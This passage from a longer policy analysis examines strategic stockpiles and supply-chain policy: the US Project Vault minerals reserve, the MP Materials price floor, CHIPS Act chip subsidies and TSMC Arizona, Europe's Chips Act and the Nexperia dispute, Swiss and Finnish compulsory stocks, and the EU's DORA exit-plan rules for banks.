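| Who lends? | EXIM, up to $10 billion, and private investors |
| Who borrows? | VaultCo |
| Who chooses the materials? | The manufacturers |
| Who buys and delivers them? | Commodity traders |
| Who pays for storage and interest? | The manufacturers |
| When may a manufacturer draw? | A set amount each year for normal use, and more when a disruption meets conditions agreed in advance |
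| Who refills? | The manufacturer, after each normal withdrawal |

A manufacturer pays little until it withdraws material, because the storage and interest costs accumulate until then. If the metal cost $20 million and storage and interest came to 6% a year, the bill would be about $26.8 million after five years and $35.8 million after ten. That is expensive if the metal still sells for $20 million, but cheap compared with closing a factory for lack of it.

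The yearly withdrawals keep the stock fresh, which should be easier than with many medicines because a battery maker uses lithium every day. The rules for emergencies are harder to get right. Unlike release by presidential order, conditions agreed in advance protect the reserve from political pressure and let manufacturers plan. But China has often delayed export licences rather than banned exports, and a contract that defines a disruption as a complete ban would not help a factory waiting months for a licence.

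The reserve also depends partly on supplies from China, the country it is meant to protect against. CSIS expects VaultCo to buy some materials there at first, because nobody else produces enough of them. If China intends to withhold a material, it can refuse to sell it to the reserve.

### How much $12 billion would buy

In 2025 the United States imported about $60 billion of critical minerals other than rare earths, according to Lin. Spending all $12 billion at those prices would buy about 73 days of imports, ignoring fees and storage.

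An average like this hides large differences between minerals. The nickel and lithium markets are big, so a 73-day stock of either would be expensive. The market for gallium, which is used in chips and radar, is tiny, with world output below 1,000 tonnes a year. VaultCo could afford several years' worth of gallium, but buying it quickly would disrupt the market for everyone else.

The stock will be much smaller than planned for some time. In September 2026 VaultCo announced agreements with two Swiss-based traders, Glencore and Mercuria. Baskaran (2026), in *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution*, says the traders are committing $1 billion, and Woolcott puts each company's share at $500 million. But Peyper (2026), in *Glencore joins US critical minerals reserve in $500m EXIM deal*, and Jamasmie (2026), in *Glencore to help build US minerals stockpile with $500M government financing*,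 report that Glencore's $500 million came from EXIM. If they are right, at least Glencore's half is public money that the company will spend on VaultCo's behalf, and it adds nothing to the $12 billion.

In October VaultCo's chair, Brett Lambert, said it would probably announce loans of several hundred million dollars, perhaps as much as $1 billion, to a first group of more than a dozen manufacturers, with a second group of similar size soon after. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported this in *特朗普政府关键矿产储备计划迈出关键一步！首批美国制造商将获最高10亿美元贷款* (2026) ("Trump administration's critical minerals reserve takes a key step"). At 2025 prices, $1 billion would pay for six days of imports.

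American defence companies worry that the reserve will compete with them for scarce metals. MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026) reports that their trade group, the Aerospace Industries Association, urged the government to "proceed with caution". EXIM replied that the project would be a "shock absorber for American manufacturers", not a competitor.

As with medical stockpiles, both can be true, because a reserve adds to demand while it fills and can ease a shortage later. The formula used earlier for oil releases gives a rough estimate of how much filling the reserve could raise prices. If VaultCo bought 5% of a metal's yearly world output in one year, and the elasticities of supply and demand added up to 0.5, the price would rise by about 10%. If they added up to 0.2, it would rise by 25%. Spreading the same purchase over five years would cut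 these increases to about 2% and 5%. The companies' warning is therefore a good argument for buying slowly, especially in small markets, but a weak argument against having a reserve.

The defence companies have a more immediate problem, because from 1 January 2027 an American rule bars them from using Chinese rare-earth magnets in military equipment. The trade group says that complying without exemptions would be impossible, because too few manufacturers outside China make the specialised magnets in quantity.

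### Price floors and the MP Materials deal

A new refinery can fail even when its customers want a second supplier. An established producer with low costs can cut its prices until the newcomer closes, then raise them again. Investors know this, so they avoid funding new refineries. Prices can also fall without any plan to harm a rival. The previous owner of Mountain Pass, a rare-earth mine in California, went bankrupt in 2015 after prices collapsed. Cheap imports ended American tungsten mining the same year.

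A price floor protects a producer from this. In July 2025 the US Defense Department promised MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass, at least $110 a kilogram for ten years for neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in magnets. The market price was then around $60. When the price is below $110, the government pays the company the difference. Once the company's planned magnet factory is running, the government receives 30% of any excess above $110. The table applies these terms to 6,000 tonnes a year, roughly what the company plans to produce.

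| Market price per kilogram | Payment per kilogram | Yearly result for the government |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | Government pays $50 | Costs $300 million |
| $90 | Government pays $20 | Costs $120 million |
| $110 | None | No cost or gain |
| $140 | Company pays $9 | Gains $54 million |

Unlike a tariff, the price guarantee lets magnet makers keep buying at the market price, so taxpayers bear the cost instead of carmakers. MP Materials still has a reason to become more efficient, because it keeps whatever it saves. The risk is that the government has committed to one company for ten years and will still be paying for the old process if a competitor finds a cheaper one. A foreign producer that keeps prices low can also make the guarantee very expensive, although it can no longer drive MP Materials out of business that way.

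A price floor keeps a producer in business but doesn't determine who gets its output. The Defense Department dealt with this separately by buying $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials and agreeing to ensure buyers for all the magnets from the company's new factory for ten years. The factory should start production in 2028 and bring the company's capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year, about a fifth of 2025 demand.

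The Commission said in RESourceEU that it would study a price floor for mines and processing plants, and it is considering similar contracts to encourage long-term purchases. It also intends to attach conditions to EU funding so that projects supply the markets they were meant for. Without them, a European refinery built partly with public money could sell its whole output elsewhere during a shortage.

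### The first 90 days and the next five years

Suppose China stopped all exports of rare earths and magnets. The European and American programmes would help at very different times.

| Programme | First 90 days | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Critical Raw Materials Act and RESourceEU | Whatever companies and governments already hold, plus existing recycling | New mines, refineries and recycling plants, if they get permits, finance and ore |
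| Project Vault | Materials already in store for participating manufacturers | The remaining stock, if there is any, and no new plants of its own |
| MP Materials deal | The company's current output | Up to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, if the new factory works |

Project Vault is the only one of these designed to provide a stock for the first 90 days, and it has barely started to fill. It also protects only its participants. RESourceEU mentions that medical device makers are among the companies rushing to secure magnets. A device maker that had not joined Project Vault would have no claim on the reserve, and neither would the hospitals it supplies.

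New plants take far longer than 90 days to build. The MP Materials factory should take about three years from the deal to its first magnets. If the United States could make 5,000 tonnes of magnets a year and needed 48,000, it would fall short by 129,000 tonnes over those three years. No government is planning a stock of that size, so a long cut-off would force many buyers to go without magnets.

Essential services need far fewer magnets than the whole economy. If hospitals, utilities and other essential users accounted for 5% of American demand, they would need 2,400 tonnes a year, less than half the domestic capacity expected by the end of 2026. Domestic plants could supply them indefinitely if the plants could make the right grades from domestic materials and the government could put essential users first. The EU has had some powers of this kind since May 2026, when its Internal Market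 Emergency and Resilience Act took effect. In a declared emergency, the Commission can ask companies about their stocks, buy jointly for several countries and issue priority orders.

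## The CHIPS Act and domestic semiconductor production

Computer chips are hard to stockpile because each type works only in products designed around it, whereas a government can store tungsten without knowing what it will be used for. Governments have therefore paid companies to build chip factories instead. The best-known programme is the American CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which has helped bring production of advanced chips to Arizona, although many of those chips have had to go to Taiwan for the final steps.

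### Why governments rarely stockpile chips

Chip factories, called fabs, build circuits on round slices of silicon called wafers. Other plants cut the wafers into chips, test them and package them, which means enclosing each chip and adding the contacts that connect it to a circuit board. The industry names each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres. The number no longer measures any part of the chip, but a lower number means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same area. Phones and data centres use the newest, "leading-edge" chips. Cars, infusion pumps and water-treatment controls mostly use older, "mature" ones, some of which cost a few cents.

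TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, says its chips go into more than 12,000 products. A government building a stockpile would have to guess which chips to store, but a manufacturer needs every chip in its design. If a device contains 50 different chips and a stockpile has a 98% chance of holding each one, the chance that it holds all 50 is 0.98^50, or 36%. Raising that chance to 95% would require a 99.9% chance for each chip. Leading-edge chips also lose much of their value within a few years, when a better generation replaces them.

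Manufacturers know which chips they need, which makes stockpiling easier. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota had its suppliers hold two to six months' worth of chips. It kept building cars in early 2021 while a chip shortage closed its rivals' plants. By September the shortage had outlasted the stock and COVID-19 had closed parts factories in South-East Asia, so Toyota cut its planned output by 40%. Most companies held much less, and the US Commerce Department found that the typical chip buyer's stock fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021.

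A leading-edge fab costs around $20 billion, and much of its equipment is out of date in about five years, so a fab kept idle on standby could lose up to $4 billion in value a year. Governments therefore subsidise fabs that run at full capacity for ordinary customers. These fabs have little spare capacity in an emergency, so someone has to decide which customers to supply first.

### How the CHIPS Act pays for factories

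America's share of the world's chip-making capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). American companies depended almost entirely on Taiwan and South Korea for leading-edge chips. The Act provided $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. Up to $6 billion of the factory money could support as much as $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees.

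It also created a tax credit for 25% of the cost of building and equipping a fab, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. On $20 billion of eligible costs, that is a credit of $7 billion instead of $5 billion. The credit has no overall limit, but a company must begin construction before 31 December 2026 to qualify.

The Commerce Department chooses which companies receive grants and pays them in stages as they finish buildings, install equipment and reach agreed levels of production. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) explains that each milestone has an expected date and a later due date. A company can miss the expected date without penalty, but it forfeits the payment if it misses the due date. If the whole project runs past a final deadline, the department can demand its earlier payments back.

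For ten years, companies that take CHIPS Act money may not expand a fab for advanced chips in China by more than 5%, or one for older types of chips by more than 10%. They can build a new fab there for older types only if it mainly serves the Chinese market. The Commerce Department can recover the whole award from a company that breaks these rules. Without them, a company could build a plant in Arizona with the subsidy and spend what it saved on a new one in China. The rules mattered most to Samsung and SK hynix, which make much of their memory in China.

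### Intel's milestones and the government's shares

Intel won the largest grant, about $7.9 billion, in November 2024 and had received about $2.2 billion of it by August 2025. The Trump administration then agreed to release the remaining $5.7 billion, along with $3.2 billion from a related defence programme, in return for 9.9% of the company.

Under the new terms, Intel no longer had to reach its remaining milestones. Its six projects would count as complete once it had spent the amount of the award on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so the department declared all six complete at once, GAO reports. The original award included a site in Ohio, where Intel doesn't expect to open its first fab until 2030.

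The government paid $8.9 billion for its Intel shares, which were worth about $44.6 billion on 15 July 2026. That is more than the $31.7 billion in direct funding that the Commerce Department had awarded to all companies. But the gain does not supply chips to a hospital that needs them, and the government gave up its power to withhold payment if Intel built too little.

The government kept some influence over who owns Intel's factories. If Intel gives up majority control of its manufacturing business, the government can buy more shares at $20 each, up to roughly 240 million according to the Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise*. At July's price, it would pay about $5 billion for shares worth $25 billion, at the expense of the other shareholders. This gives Intel a strong reason not to sell the factories, but doesn't oblige it to build new ones.

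The department has since asked for shares in return for several other awards. Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service fear that public ownership will lead to favouritism. The government now gains financially when Intel does well, which gives it a reason to steer contracts to Intel even if a competitor would make the chip supply more secure.

### TSMC Arizona, from announcement to production

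TSMC chose Phoenix for its first advanced American fab in May 2020, two years before the Act passed. The company planned to spend $12 billion and make 20,000 wafers a month.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | TSMC announces the first fab, with production due in 2024 |
| December 2022 | It announces a second fab, due in 2026 |
| July 2023 | It delays the first fab to 2025, citing a shortage of workers who can install the equipment |
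| January 2024 | It delays the second fab by at least a year, partly because of uncertainty over its grant |
| November 2024 | The government finalises $6.6 billion in grants and about $5 billion in loans |
| Late 2024 | The first fab starts volume production of 4-nanometer chips |
| July 2026 | TSMC raises its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion |
| Third quarter of 2027 | The second fab is due to start making 3-nanometer chips |

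TSMC's first Arizona fab took about four and a half years from announcement to production, and the second should take slightly longer. After installing the equipment, a company can need up to a year to test the production lines and increase output, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*, and making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps.

TSMC's Arizona plant produces a share of usable chips comparable to that in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. Focus Taiwan reports that the plant made a profit of $514 million in 2025, its first full year of production. This answers the common objection that Americans could not run such a fab profitably, though it is little evidence of how profitable the plant would be without subsidies.

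Estimates of the first fab's current output vary too widely to be useful. Its planned output of 20,000 wafers a month would be about 1.4% of TSMC's worldwide capacity in 2024. A wafer holds about 640 chips of 100 square millimetres, so if 90% of them work, the fab would make about 11.5 million working chips a month.

Lisa Su, the head of the chip designer AMD, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more than chips from Taiwan. If a $1,000 device contains $100 of these chips, the premium adds at most $20. TSMC expects its new overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points, according to TrendForce (2026). The company can easily afford this, since its margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026.

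Packaging remains the biggest gap. TrendForce reports that TSMC sent its first Arizona chips to Taiwan for advanced packaging. TSMC plans its own packaging plants in Arizona, and Amkor, a packaging company, intends to open one nearby in 2028. In January 2025 the Commerce Department awarded $100 million each to three American packaging research projects, but GAO found that one had stopped work, one had lost its award and the third had received no money. *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the department signed awards worth $775 million in September 2026. Those awards are for quantum computing and will not add packaging capacity for the Arizona chips.

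### What the programme had delivered by late 2026

The Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion by April 2026, 42% of what it had awarded. Intel's payments inflate that share. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion of $23.3 billion, or 22%, mostly for reaching milestones. They had completed 24 milestones, all by their due dates, and had 125 still to reach. The last project should finish in 2033.

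Besides TSMC's first fab, new domestic production includes Intel's newest process, which it started using in Arizona in 2025, and a fab that Texas Instruments opened in Texas for chips made with older processes. Several other large projects are years behind their original schedules.

| Plant | Earlier start date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 |
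| Samsung, Texas | 2024 | 2025, which it also missed |
| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 |
| Micron, New York | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 |
| Amkor, packaging in Arizona | 2027 | 2028 |

The government caused part of the delay by taking 25 months to finalise its first award. Skilled workers were also scarce, and Intel lacked customers. TSMC had pushed its second fab back to 2028, but demand for AI chips has since led it to move the date forward to 2027.

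In May 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group forecast that the United States would have 28% of the world's capacity for advanced processors by 2032, up from 0% in 2022. Its share of all chip-making capacity would rise only from 10% to 14%. The association represents companies that receive the subsidies, and the forecast depends on projects that have since been delayed, but it was also made before TSMC added $200 billion to its plans. Once TSMC has built all its announced fabs, about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips should be in Arizona. Most of the rest will be in Taiwan, where it plans 13 more advanced fabs and packaging plants, Focus Taiwan reports.

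### Europe's target and the Nexperia dispute

The EU's first Chips Act took effect in September 2023 with a target of 20% of world chip production by value in 2030, about twice Europe's share at the time. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors judged that the EU was very unlikely to meet the target. The Commission itself forecast 11.7%. Governments and companies had committed more than €52 billion to factories by late 2025, but Intel had cancelled its planned fab in Magdeburg, Germany, which would have been the largest project.

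In autumn 2025, European carmakers almost ran out of some of the cheapest chips they use. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes tens of billions of simple components a year. It produces many of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester but was sending about 70% of its output to China for packaging. On 30 September the Dutch government gave itself the power to block Nexperia's management decisions because it feared Wingtech was moving technology and production out of Europe. China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant.

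European fabs could not solve the problem, because carmakers could not use the wafers until they were packaged. Other companies make similar components, but manufacturers have to test a replacement before using it in a car. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico in late October. China began to allow exports again in November, after talks with the United States, and the Dutch government suspended its order. Nexperia's European and Chinese operations remained in dispute, and the European side had stopped sending wafers to China.

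The two governments and the company each withheld something during this dispute, and a parts buyer had no influence over any of them. Holding a stock of chips would have helped buyers most. A manufacturer that makes 10,000 infusion pumps a year, each containing $40 of mature chips, could hold a year's supply for $400,000.

According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as Chips Act 2.0, Europe still knows too little about its chip supply chains to prepare well for a crisis. The proposal would set up a platform where companies share supply information. It would also support a European fab for leading-edge chips, with trial production possible between 2030 and 2033. Parliament and national governments have yet to agree on the proposal. A separate plan for managing crises is due by mid-2027.

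For severe shortages, Chips Act 2.0 includes priority orders and common purchasing, which are both in the first Act too. With a priority order, the Commission can make certain chip plants serve critical users, such as health care and energy, before their other customers. The EU used neither tool in the Nexperia dispute, and they would probably have helped little. The Commission could have ordered more wafers from Hamburg, but it could not have ordered a factory in China to package them. Priority orders would be much more useful if Europe had packaging plants to go with its fabs.

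### Which cut-offs the new factories would cover

Supporters of the CHIPS Act argue that domestic chip factories protect the country when foreign supplies stop. How much protection they provide depends on which supply stops and how much the new factories themselves rely on it.

| What stops | What the new American fabs could do | What could still stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge chips from Taiwan | Keep making designs already in production in Arizona | Packaging in Taiwan |
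| Mature chips from China | Replace some, mainly from fabs such as Texas Instruments' | Packaging and testing abroad |
| Parts and service for Dutch lithography machines | Run until machines need repair | One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns |
| Chemicals from Japan | Run on their stocks | Some light-sensitive chemicals expire within months |
| Local electricity or water | Nothing | A storm or drought at the site |

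If a blockade cut off Taiwan, the Arizona fab could keep making wafers, but companies would need somewhere else to package many of the chips. Plants in the United States, South Korea or Malaysia could package some of them after adapting their lines. The fab could also have problems if it needed spare parts or engineers from its parent company.

A buyer would wait much longer for a chip that fabs in Arizona don't already make. Moving a design to a different manufacturing process can take a year or more, and a wafer then takes three to four months to go through an advanced fab. Building another fab takes over four years. A company with less than five days' stock, which was typical in 2021, would have stopped production long before the new chips arrived.

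In a July 2019 export dispute, Japan tightened its licensing of three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Their fabs kept running because Japan still issued some licences and the companies found other sources. American fabs would need the same flexibility in a similar dispute, and they also depend on some of the minerals whose export China controls.

Concentrating chip production in Phoenix reduces dependence on Taiwan but increases dependence on Arizona's power and water. Local outages can seriously disrupt production. In February 2021, a utility cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin during a winter storm. The fab took more than a month to recover, and the stoppage affected about 71,000 wafers.

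Domestic chip production helps essential services only if they can get some of the chips. Apple, Nvidia and AMD already buy from TSMC Arizona, and a hospital's equipment supplier would have to compete with them. The US government can use the Defense Production Act to put essential orders first. Hospitals and utilities would need only a small part of 11.5 million chips a month, but most of their equipment uses older types of chip that the Phoenix fab doesn't make. Having a fab in the country also doesn't protect buyers if its owner withholds supplies, unless the government can run the fab, as with the EU's reserved vaccine plants.

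### Whether the subsidies were worth the money

Critics of the subsidies argue that taxpayers paid for investment that would have happened anyway, and their best example is TSMC. The company chose Arizona before the Act existed, and its $6.6 billion in grants equals less than two weeks of its current sales, which reached $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 张 in *台积电法说会* ("TSMC earnings call"). TSMC has since promised another $200 billion without a larger grant, at a time of strong demand for AI chips and American threats of tariffs. President Trump made a broader version of the argument in March 2025, when he called on Congress to scrap the Act and said tariffs were a better incentive.

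Supporters reply that companies were already relying on the subsidies. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that found chip companies began hiring in June 2021, when the Senate passed an early version of the subsidies. TSMC and Samsung also delayed projects while they waited for awards. TSMC's first fab trained workers and attracted suppliers, which may be part of what makes its later investments possible. This is good evidence that the subsidies affected timing, but weaker evidence that the fabs would not exist without them.

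The claim that TSMC expanded without more help also leaves out the tax credit. If all of the $100 billion it added in July 2026 qualified, the credit would be worth $35 billion, more than all the direct awards under the Act. *President Trump speaks at TSMC groundbreaking ceremony in north Phoenix* (Corrado, Pardo and Spector, 2026) reports that TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona phase on 4 December. That was less than four weeks before the deadline for the credit. Demand may explain the timing just as well, but the public cost of the expansion could be large either way.

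Whether the CHIPS Act subsidies are good insurance depends mostly on the risk of losing chip supplies from Taiwan. The Commerce Department estimated that the 2021 shortage cost the American economy $240 billion, but that shortage involved mainly mature chips, and only about 10% of the awards made by January 2025 went to fabs for mature and current-generation chips. If the grants and credits eventually cost $100 billion and the new factories prevented a quarter of the damage from a similar shortage, they would save $60 billion, less than the subsidies cost.

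A war over Taiwan would be far worse, reducing American output by 6.7% in the first year, according to a 2024 estimate by Bloomberg Economics. That is about $2 trillion at the economy's current size. The subsidies would break even at a 50% chance of war if the factories prevented a tenth of that loss, or at a 20% chance if they prevented a quarter. These figures understate the value of the subsidies because they leave out the ordinary value of the chips. They also assume that someone can package the chips during the war, so a few billion dollars for packaging plants would probably add more protection than the same money spent on another fab.

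## Legal duties on companies and essential services to prepare

In 2021 the typical American chip buyer held less than five days' stock, and no law required it to hold more. Governments can order companies to prepare instead of leaving the decision to them. Some companies, such as Swiss fuel importers, must keep physical stock. Others, such as European banks and American hospitals, must write and test plans, which are much harder to check.

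### Why a company may store too little

Suppose a distributor could store one more unit of a drug for $8 a year, including space, interest and spoilage. Each year there is a 2% chance of a disruption in which someone needs that unit. Running out would cost the distributor $150 in lost profit and goodwill, so storing the unit would prevent an average loss of only $3 a year, and the distributor does not store it. But a patient who goes without the drug loses far more. If the total loss to everyone is $1,000, storing the unit would prevent an average loss of $20 a year.

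With h for the yearly holding cost, p for the chance of disruption, m for the company's own loss and v for the full loss:

the company stores the unit if h < p × m

society gains from storing it if h < p × v

At these costs, the distributor would store the unit only if the yearly chance of disruption were above 5.3%, while society would gain at anything above 0.8%. Between those two figures, the distributor will store the unit only if it is paid or ordered to. A subsidy of a little over $5 a unit would be enough. A legal duty would also get the unit stored, but the distributor would bear the $5 cost unless it could raise its prices.

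The loss v that each extra unit prevents falls as the stock grows, because the first units go to the patients who need them most. With these numbers, a government should stop adding to the duty once the next unit would prevent a loss of only $400. The government also has to guess p, the yearly chance of a shortage. If the true chance is 0.5%, a unit that would prevent a $1,000 loss saves society an average of $5 a year but costs $8, so the duty wastes money.

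### Price controls and public stocks

The company's loss m is small partly because it can't charge what the drug is worth in a shortage. If it could earn $400 from the stored unit, it would break even without a legal duty to store it. Companies know that governments seldom allow such prices for medicines or fuel.

Wright and Williams (1982), in *The Roles of Public and Private Storage in Managing Oil Import Disruptions*, argue that public storage is justified only if something distorts the private market. Their example is a price ceiling that a government can't rule out imposing later. Traders who expect a ceiling store less oil today, even if the government never imposes one. A public stock can offset much of the harm this causes.

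However, a public stock discourages private storage, because a release lowers the price that traders can get in a crisis. If a government stores 100 units and traders respond by holding 40 fewer, the country gains only 60, and each extra unit costs the public two-thirds more than it seemed to. How much traders cut back is disputed. *Inventory Optimization in the U.S. Petroleum Industry*, a modelling study, found that companies build up inventories during a disruption but do not simply absorb the oil released from public stocks. This is encouraging for a government releasing oil in a crisis, but it doesn't settle whether companies held less beforehand because they expected the release.

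A duty to hold stock has a milder version of the same problem. A company that already kept 30 days' supply as a precaution adds at most 60 days when the law requires 90.

### Do companies really underinvest?

Capponi, Du and Stiglitz (2024) conclude in *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?* that companies near the start of a supply chain build too little capacity, because they pay for a larger factory while much of the benefit goes to customers further down the chain. In their model, this underinvestment occurs even without rare, large shocks and pushes buyers toward spot markets, where they buy at the day's price without a long-term contract. The paper's suggested remedies are incentives to build capacity, less reliance on spot markets and more competition.

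In *Supply Chain Resilience*, Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier (2023) find that the best policy depends on how customers respond to price changes. In their model, producers need one critical input and may lose their supplier. A producer can arrange a supplier at home, one abroad, both or neither, as Chicago Policy Review's *Should Policy Makers Push for Supply Chain Resilience?* explains. If customers are equally sensitive to price changes at every price level, the best policy is to subsidise having both suppliers rather than to bring production home. If customers become more sensitive as prices rise, a government generally needs two policy tools, and it may do better by influencing where companies invest than by encouraging a second supplier. In that case, companies may also invest too much in resilience.

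This can happen when a company prepares partly to take its rivals' customers. Suppose a second supplier costs a carmaker $8 million a year, and there is a 10% chance of a disruption in which it would earn the carmaker an extra $100 million. The carmaker's expected gain is $10 million, which is more than the cost. But if $70 million of those earnings would come from buyers who could have bought a similar car elsewhere, society's expected gain is only $3 million, which is less than the cost.

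These are theoretical results, and which one applies depends on the market. A cheap hospital drug with two or three manufacturers and thin margins looks much more like the case Capponi and colleagues describe, because patients can't switch if there is no rival supplier. Grossman and colleagues also treat the risk of disruption as fixed, whatever the buyer does. This fits a storm better than a supplier that withholds goods, since the supplier may be less inclined to withhold them if its customers have an alternative.

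### Switzerland's compulsory stocks

Switzerland, which has no coast and imports all its oil, has one of the most thorough systems of compulsory stocks. The Federal Office for National Economic Supply (FONES) signs contracts with companies that import or first sell certain foods, fuels, medicines and fertilisers. Each contract specifies the good, its quantity and quality, and where it must be stored. FONES's *Strategic stockpiling* puts the number of companies at around 280 at the end of 2025. The companies own the goods and rotate them through their ordinary sales.

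The office (BWL in German) publishes what it requires companies to hold and what they actually hold. These figures for selected goods come from its yearly supervision report, *Berichterstattung über die Aufsichtstätigkeit und die Garantiefonds der Pflichtlagerorganisationen* (2026).

| Good | Months of cover required | Target | Held at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread wheat | 4 | 139,010 tonnes | 160,000 tonnes |
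| Cooking oils and fats | 4 | 38,950 tonnes | 36,500 tonnes |
| Protein feed for livestock | 2 | 79,030 tonnes | 79,500 tonnes |
| Petrol | 4.5 | 1,078,000 m³ | 1,116,650 m³ |
| Aviation fuel | 3 | 497,000 m³ | 367,670 m³ |
| Antibiotics and other anti-infectives for people | 3 | 12,417 kg | 13,275 kg |
| General immunoglobulins (antibodies from donated blood) | 2 | 375 kg | 58 kg |

Consumers pay for most of this. Each industry runs a guarantee fund, which collects a levy on imports or first sales and pays companies for storage, interest and any fall in the value of their stock. This brings a company's own holding cost close to zero, so it has little reason to resist the duty. The federal government also guarantees bank loans for the goods. The system cost CHF 137 million in 2025, or about CHF 15 per resident. FONES's *Report on Strategic Stockpiling 2023* (2023) puts the 1995 cost at CHF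 43 per resident and attributes the fall since then mainly to smaller stocks, especially of oil, and to low interest rates.

Switzerland has no large underground gas store, so companies store heating oil instead, for plants that can burn either fuel. Two companies supply all the country's blood-bag systems. If one stopped supplying, a blood service that relied on it would need four to eight weeks to adapt its equipment to the other's system. The required stock of bags lasts three months, which leaves some margin. Importers also had to store seed for forage crops until the 1990s, when the government ended that duty because farmers bought too little of the seed to keep the stock fresh.

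### What happened when the Swiss used them

Medicines are released from the compulsory stocks most often. Companies drew on them in 416 cases between 2019 and 2022, and FONES reports that hospitals always had the medication they needed. FONES is judging its own system, but the number of withdrawals shows that the stock was usable. In 2022 the government also released diesel, petrol, heating oil and jet fuel when low water on the Rhine, foreign rail problems and French strikes held up imports.

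The food and feed stocks were first used in September 2026, when drought again left too little water in the Rhine and the Danube for loaded barges. Soya meal was plentiful on the world market, but not enough could reach Switzerland. FONES's *Release of compulsory stocks* explains that an official called the delegate for national economic supply may release up to 20% of a stock without a formal request. He did so for protein feed from 1 September. Companies had taken 9.5% of the stock by 8 October, according to the economics ministry's announcement *Niedrigwasser belastet Lieferketten für Protein-Futtermittel* (WBF, 2026). The ministry then authorised larger withdrawals.

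That is about 7,600 tonnes in just over five weeks, or 200 tonnes a day, so the stock supplied roughly 15% of normal use, which is about 1,300 tonnes a day. At that rate, a stock meant to last two months would last about 13. The official target, like the IEA's 90-day rule for oil, is calculated as if all imports stop.

Aviation fuel has been the weak point. The companies' stock was 26% below target at the end of 2025. By April 2026, during the Hormuz crisis, it would have lasted 72 days instead of 90, according to Bluewin's *Switzerland has less petroleum in storage than it should have* (2026). Swissinfo's *Swiss aviation fuel reserves below mandatory levels* attributes the shortfall to the quick recovery of flying after COVID-19, which raised the target, and to the three years new importers get to build up their share. The Rhine then fell, and on 7 October BWL's *Versorgungslage* (2026)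 warned that jet fuel could run short from the middle of the month. A week later the government released some of the stock for Zurich airport, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland releases fuel reserves to ease shortage risks at Zurich airport* (2026).

The shortfall in immunoglobulins has a different cause. Manufacturers could not deliver enough, so the government suspended the storage duty for all of 2025. A duty to store a product therefore achieves little if a government introduces it during a shortage.

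### Finland's emergency supply system

Finland relies more on the state. Its reserves cover nine months of grain consumption and five months of oil and gas needs, according to *Finland’s strategic reserves model sets an example for Europe in crisis preparedness* (Hivert, 2026). The grain cover is more than twice the Swiss cover for bread wheat. But Switzerland obliges companies to store a wider range of goods, according to a Swiss review described in *Federal Council carries out clarifications on compulsory food stocks* (The Swiss Times, 2024).

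Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency owns the state's stocks. Nordic Labour Journal's *Finnish preparedness* reports that they are kept in warehouses around the country, most of them privately owned. Importers and manufacturers of fuel and medicines must also hold compulsory stocks, and companies can agree to hold security stocks in return for help with the cost. Compulsory medicine stocks must cover between three and ten months. *Obligatory storing of medicines*, from the medicines regulator Fimea, explains that Fimea supervises these stocks and the supply agency compensates the companies.

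Energy users pay for the system through a small fee. At the rates in the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Finances*, a household that uses 5,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year pays 65 cents, and a driver who buys 1,000 litres of petrol pays €6.80.

Finland classifies the details of its stocks, whereas Switzerland publishes them to the tonne. Secrecy makes it harder for a hostile supplier to work out how long it would have to withhold supplies. It also prevents outsiders from noticing shortfalls like the one Swiss journalists found in aviation fuel.

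Finland opened its state stock of masks and other medical equipment in March 2020, when most of Europe was searching for any. The existing stock was reliable, but the agency managing it ran into trouble when it tried to buy more. It ordered Chinese masks through Finnish intermediaries, the masks turned out to be unfit for hospital use, and the head of the agency resigned.

### European banks and their technology suppliers

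The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial companies to prepare for disruptions to services they can't stockpile, such as cloud computing. It has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and many others.

DORA requires a bank to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The bank must identify alternatives, work out how to move its data and operations, and test the plan sufficiently. Its contract must also oblige the supplier to keep serving it during a transition period. The bank must keep a register of all its technology contracts and consider whether it depends too heavily on one supplier.

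The transition period matters most if a supplier leaves on bad terms but obeys the contract. Suppose a bank needs 18 months to move its payment system and the contract guarantees 12 months of continued service. The bank then has to cover the other six months some other way. If the supplier breaks the contract and cuts the service off overnight, the bank has to cover all 18 months, even though it has a claim for damages.

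Most financial companies must test the systems behind critical functions every year. Larger companies that regulators select must also take a tougher test at least every three years, in which specialists imitate real attackers against live systems. These tests mostly cover intrusions and failures, so a bank can pass them without ever having run for a day on its alternative supplier.

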